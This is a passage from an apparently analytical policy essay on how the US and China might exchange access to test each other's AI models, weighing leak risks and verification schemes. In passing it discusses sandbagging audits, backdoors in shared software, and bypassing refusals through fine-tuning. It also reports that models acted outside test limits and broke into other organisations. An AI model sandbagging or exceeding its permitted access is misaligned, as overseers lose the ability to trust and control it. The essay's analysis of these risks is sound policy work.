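To even out the gains, China would have to add something the Americans could not get otherwise, such as an unreleased model. But nobody can measure these percentages reliably, and each government would have a reason to understate what it already knew. The United States, for example, would be very unlikely to tell Beijing what its intelligence services had learned about Chinese models.

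A third possible standard is equal risk, measured by each company's expected loss from a leak. That loss is zero for the weights of Kimi K3, which are already public, but could be very large for a closed American model. Equal risk would therefore mean shallow access to the American model and deep access to an unreleased Chinese one. The country with the more valuable models would like this standard, but the other would object that it had to reveal more because it had less to lose.

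A workable compromise might require both sides to allow the same operations, but count only models that the visitor cannot already obtain. It should also account for timing. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train away its refusals and nobody can recall it, so American evaluators would gain most from testing a Chinese open model in the weeks before publication. Chinese evaluators would gain from access to a closed American model even after its release. Trading early access to open models for API access to closed ones would give each side access it lacked, although the terms would look unequal on paper.

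### Which kinds of cooperation are risky?

The most systematic comparison of the risks comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They identify four:

- Cooperation could advance AI's abilities worldwide, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival catch up with the country that shares its knowledge.
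- It could expose secrets from other fields, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate four areas of work against these risks. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, protocols are agreed procedures and best practices, and infrastructure includes shared computers and software.

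| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

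Evaluations could help a rival because good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress. Tests on weapons or hacking draw on specialist knowledge that a state may want to keep secret. If evaluators work together on a real model, each may also get privileged access to the other's systems, though Bucknall and colleagues think it unlikely that a partner could do harm completely undetected.

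Verification gives away less because it can be limited to a claim that both sides already know. Finding out what data a model was trained on could reveal almost anything, whereas checking whether it was trained on one named dataset gives a yes or no. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The sensors have a fixed resolution, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Both sides would also trust verification tools more if they developed them together. A partner could hide a flaw that let it fake compliance, but publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make that harder.

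Protocols are safer still because they mostly record existing knowledge, and nobody needs access to a model to write them. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products. The best-practice protocol that American and Chinese delegations discussed in May, reported in TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026), is an example of this safer work. Two of the paper's authors have since written about verification with Chinese co-authors, in the November paper by Shih and colleagues.

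These ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to compare the benefits of each area. A protocol with minimal risk might also do little good. The evaluation ratings cover everything from sharing a public benchmark to testing a model together, so access to a rival's unreleased model is probably riskier than those ratings suggest. The paper doesn't advise against cooperation on evaluations, but it suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content. Those are not the dangers that would lead a government to ask for access to a rival's model.

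### Replies and later proposals

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), published three months before that paper, was more cautious. It warned that a test of hacking skill could also be used as training material for hacking, and that research on models' internals had in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. It recommended that the United States stick to subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where China had practical experience to offer.

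Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is more willing to share technical methods. He considers ways to test for dangerous abilities among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he argues, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. But Sheehan expects each country to act on its own, without binding agreements. Officials would learn whether the other side had thought seriously about a risk by talking to them, which requires no access to their models.

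Researchers also disagree about what to test. Bucknall and colleagues treat weapons tests as especially sensitive, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, since neither government wants third parties to acquire these weapons. Both can be right if the two governments discuss the shared danger but keep their best test questions secret. The US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, so American officials have relevant experience but could share only part of it.

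A Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful abilities comes closest to mutual access. Its meaning is unclear enough that Center for American Progress wanted a working group to explore it. Other proposals ask for less:

- The United States and China proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.
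- In October, Yuyuan Tantian called for common definitions of serious risk, and for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country fails to do so.
- Two Tsinghua scholars quoted in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) suggested regular talks between officials and technical experts, and a crisis channel.

### The argument for deep access

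The case for going further than these proposals has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Shallow tests miss dangers that deeper tests would find.
2. A danger that testers miss in one country's model can harm the other country.
3. Safeguards can keep leaks small.
4. So both countries gain by granting each other deep access.

**Shallow tests miss dangers.** The fine-tuning experiments support this premise well, since training recovered far more suppressed knowledge than prompting did. The strongest objection is that deep tests also miss a great deal. In the auditing game on sandbagging, the team still misjudged most of the models after it was allowed to train them. A foreign team would probably have less time, and politicians might treat its clean result as proof of safety. This objection doesn't refute the premise, which requires only that deeper tests find more, but it reduces what a government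 should give up to get them.

**A missed danger can harm the other country.** German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot all acted outside the intended limits of their tests, and that some of them broke into other organisations. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that some of the most serious risks "do not stop at national borders".

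But repairing a rival's model can create a different danger. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. In the 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. It later withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because it feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, if American evaluators helped make a Chinese model more reliable, China's army might trust it with more important tasks. This is a serious objection to fixing general unreliability, but a much weaker one to stopping a public model from helping with pathogens, since no army needs that help from a public model.

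**Safeguards can keep leaks small.** They can probably stop visitors from stealing the weights during a short visit, but not from remembering a useful method. The risk also accumulates. If each visit has an independent chance q of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in n visits is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each visit carries a 2 per cent chance of leaking secrets, ten visits carry an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak. Safeguards that are good enough for an occasional test of one model may therefore be inadequate for routine tests of every model. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress accelerates.

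Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that both countries gain, because a state might use what it finds to attack. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, told an audience in July that the United States needed talks to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, Chow reported. She was speaking about dialogue, but model tests would reveal far more. Chinese officials have every reason to expect American evaluators to think this way, and to think this way themselves.

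The danger depends on the kind of finding. If evaluators discover that a model can help a terrorist make a virus, they gain little by keeping it secret, since the virus could reach their own country. If they discover a phrase that makes the model miss an intrusion, they could use it against every network that the model protects. An agreement could limit tests to the first kind of finding, but evaluators who bypass a model's refusals in order to measure its knowledge will also have learned how to bypass them.

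The argument also assumes that the rival has to do the testing. The host's own institute could run the same deep tests without revealing anything abroad, but a rival's own test gives it a result it can believe. That matters because, according to *The U.S. and China Will Never Trust Each Other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

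For each government, the exchange is worthwhile only if

V + S > L

where V is the value of testing the rival's model, S is the value of hearing what the rival finds in its own, and L is the expected loss from leaks and misuse. For Washington, V is close to zero when the Chinese model is already public, and L is large because the American model is closed. For Beijing, V is large and L is small. The argument for deep access therefore gives Beijing a much better reason to agree than Washington, unless China offers models before their release.

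### Arrangements that need less access

If the main benefit is a result that both sides can believe, they may be able to get it more easily. The two institutes could exchange tests, and each host could run the other's questions on its own model and return the answers. They could use the same public software, such as the British institute's Inspect, which Bucknall and colleagues consider low-risk to share.

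The host would not have to admit anyone, but it could invent answers. The visitor could guard against this by repeating a random sample of questions through an API. If the host had falsified a share f of the answers, and the visitor could recognise a false one, the chance of catching at least one in k checks would be about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the host falsified a tenth of the answers, checking 30 at random would give the visitor a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. In practice the visitor would have to repeat each question several times, because a model's answers vary even when nobody has tampered with them. Sampling would also not expose a host that used the same weak model throughout. The Americans could repeat the entire test of an open Chinese model on their own machines, but the Chinese could not do that with a closed American one.

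A third country or neutral body could test models for both governments and give each the same summary. Foreign results already inform experts in China. For example, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) discussed the British institute's report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on American models. But Beijing would not regard the British institute as neutral, because Britain is an American ally and the institute briefly lost early access at Washington's request.

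Finding a body that even one country accepts is hard. Critics in the United States have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI risk (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). A neutral body would also need skilled staff, most of whom have worked for American or Chinese organisations, and it would hold both countries' secrets in one place.

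Access could also start with released models and deepen in stages. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a similar phased approach for talks on incidents. The early stages would require little from either government and let the teams learn to work together. RAND points out that a history of contact between experts helped the United States share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

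| Arrangement | What the host still reveals | What the visitor reveals | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged tests | Answers or scores | All its questions, and perhaps its methods | The host falsifies results or uses a weaker model |
| Neutral evaluator | The model, but only to the neutral body | Its questions, but only to the neutral body | Either side recruits or hacks the evaluator |
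| Staged access | Little at first, more later | Public questions at first, better ones later | Either side behaves well until the secrets are worth stealing |

Good behaviour in an early stage is weak evidence of good behaviour later, because a spy gains nothing by stealing a public model. The stakes should therefore rise gradually with each stage, so that a government that cheats loses more in future access than it gains.

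### An exchange in two stages

Suppose CAISI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology agree to test how much models can help with biology, using published questions and harmless stand-ins. In the first stage, the Chinese team gets 2,000 queries to a closed American model that is already on sale. CAISI gets 2,000 queries to Moonshot's hosted version of Kimi K3, along with Moonshot's own biology results.

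CAISI also puts the questions to its downloaded copy of the model. If the answers differ markedly from those it got through the API, Moonshot's service may be running another version. CAISI can then fine-tune its copy to look for abilities the API test missed. If the score rises from 40 to 60 per cent, and questions kept out of the training show that the knowledge was already in the model, the API test understated the model's ability by 20 percentage points. CAISI could share that result with the Chinese team, which could check it on its own copy. Both governments would then have evidence of how much fine-tuning access adds to an evaluation, without putting a closed model at risk.

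In the second stage, each company has an unreleased model. Moonshot plans to publish its model's weights, and the American company plans to sell access. Six weeks before release, each company provides a helpful-only version through an API for 20 working days and agrees to fine-tune it on a few public examples that the visitors supply. That leaves about two weeks to fix any problems the visitors find.

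| | Stage one: released models | Stage two: unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI learns | Whether the hosted model matches the public one, and what API tests miss | Whether a model that anyone will soon be able to download is dangerous |
| The Chinese institute learns | How an American product handles biology | What the next American model can do, and how large the American lead is |
| The American side gives up | 2,000 answers and its public questions | Early knowledge of its model, and answers without refusals |
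| The Chinese side gives up | Moonshot's test results and its public questions | The same as the American side, plus its release plans for the weights |
| A host could cheat by | Giving the visitors' account a more cautious model | Showing a weaker model, or one with dangerous knowledge removed |
| A visitor could cheat by | Using the account for other work | Training its own models on the answers, or hiding a flaw it found |

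Concealing flaws found during testing would be the hardest kind of cheating to prove. A host could plant a weakness in the test version and see whether the visitors reported it, but any who said nothing might have missed it. The problem would be worse for Moonshot, which could not repair copies of its model that people had already downloaded.

A false model would be easier to detect, at least if it came from a Chinese company. Before the test, each company would give the visitors a cryptographic hash of the weights it intended to release. When Moonshot published its model, CAISI could check the weights against the hash, repeat the fine-tuning and ask the same questions. If Moonshot had shown a weaker model, CAISI would probably know within weeks. Moonshot could avoid this check by keeping its strongest model private, but would lose the benefits of an open release.

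The American model would stay closed, so the Chinese team could only repeat its questions through the public product, with the filters and refusals back in place. If the American company had cheated, China might never find out. To offer China equal assurance, the company would have to go further than Moonshot, for example by letting a machine that both sides trusted confirm that the tested weights were the ones used in the public product.
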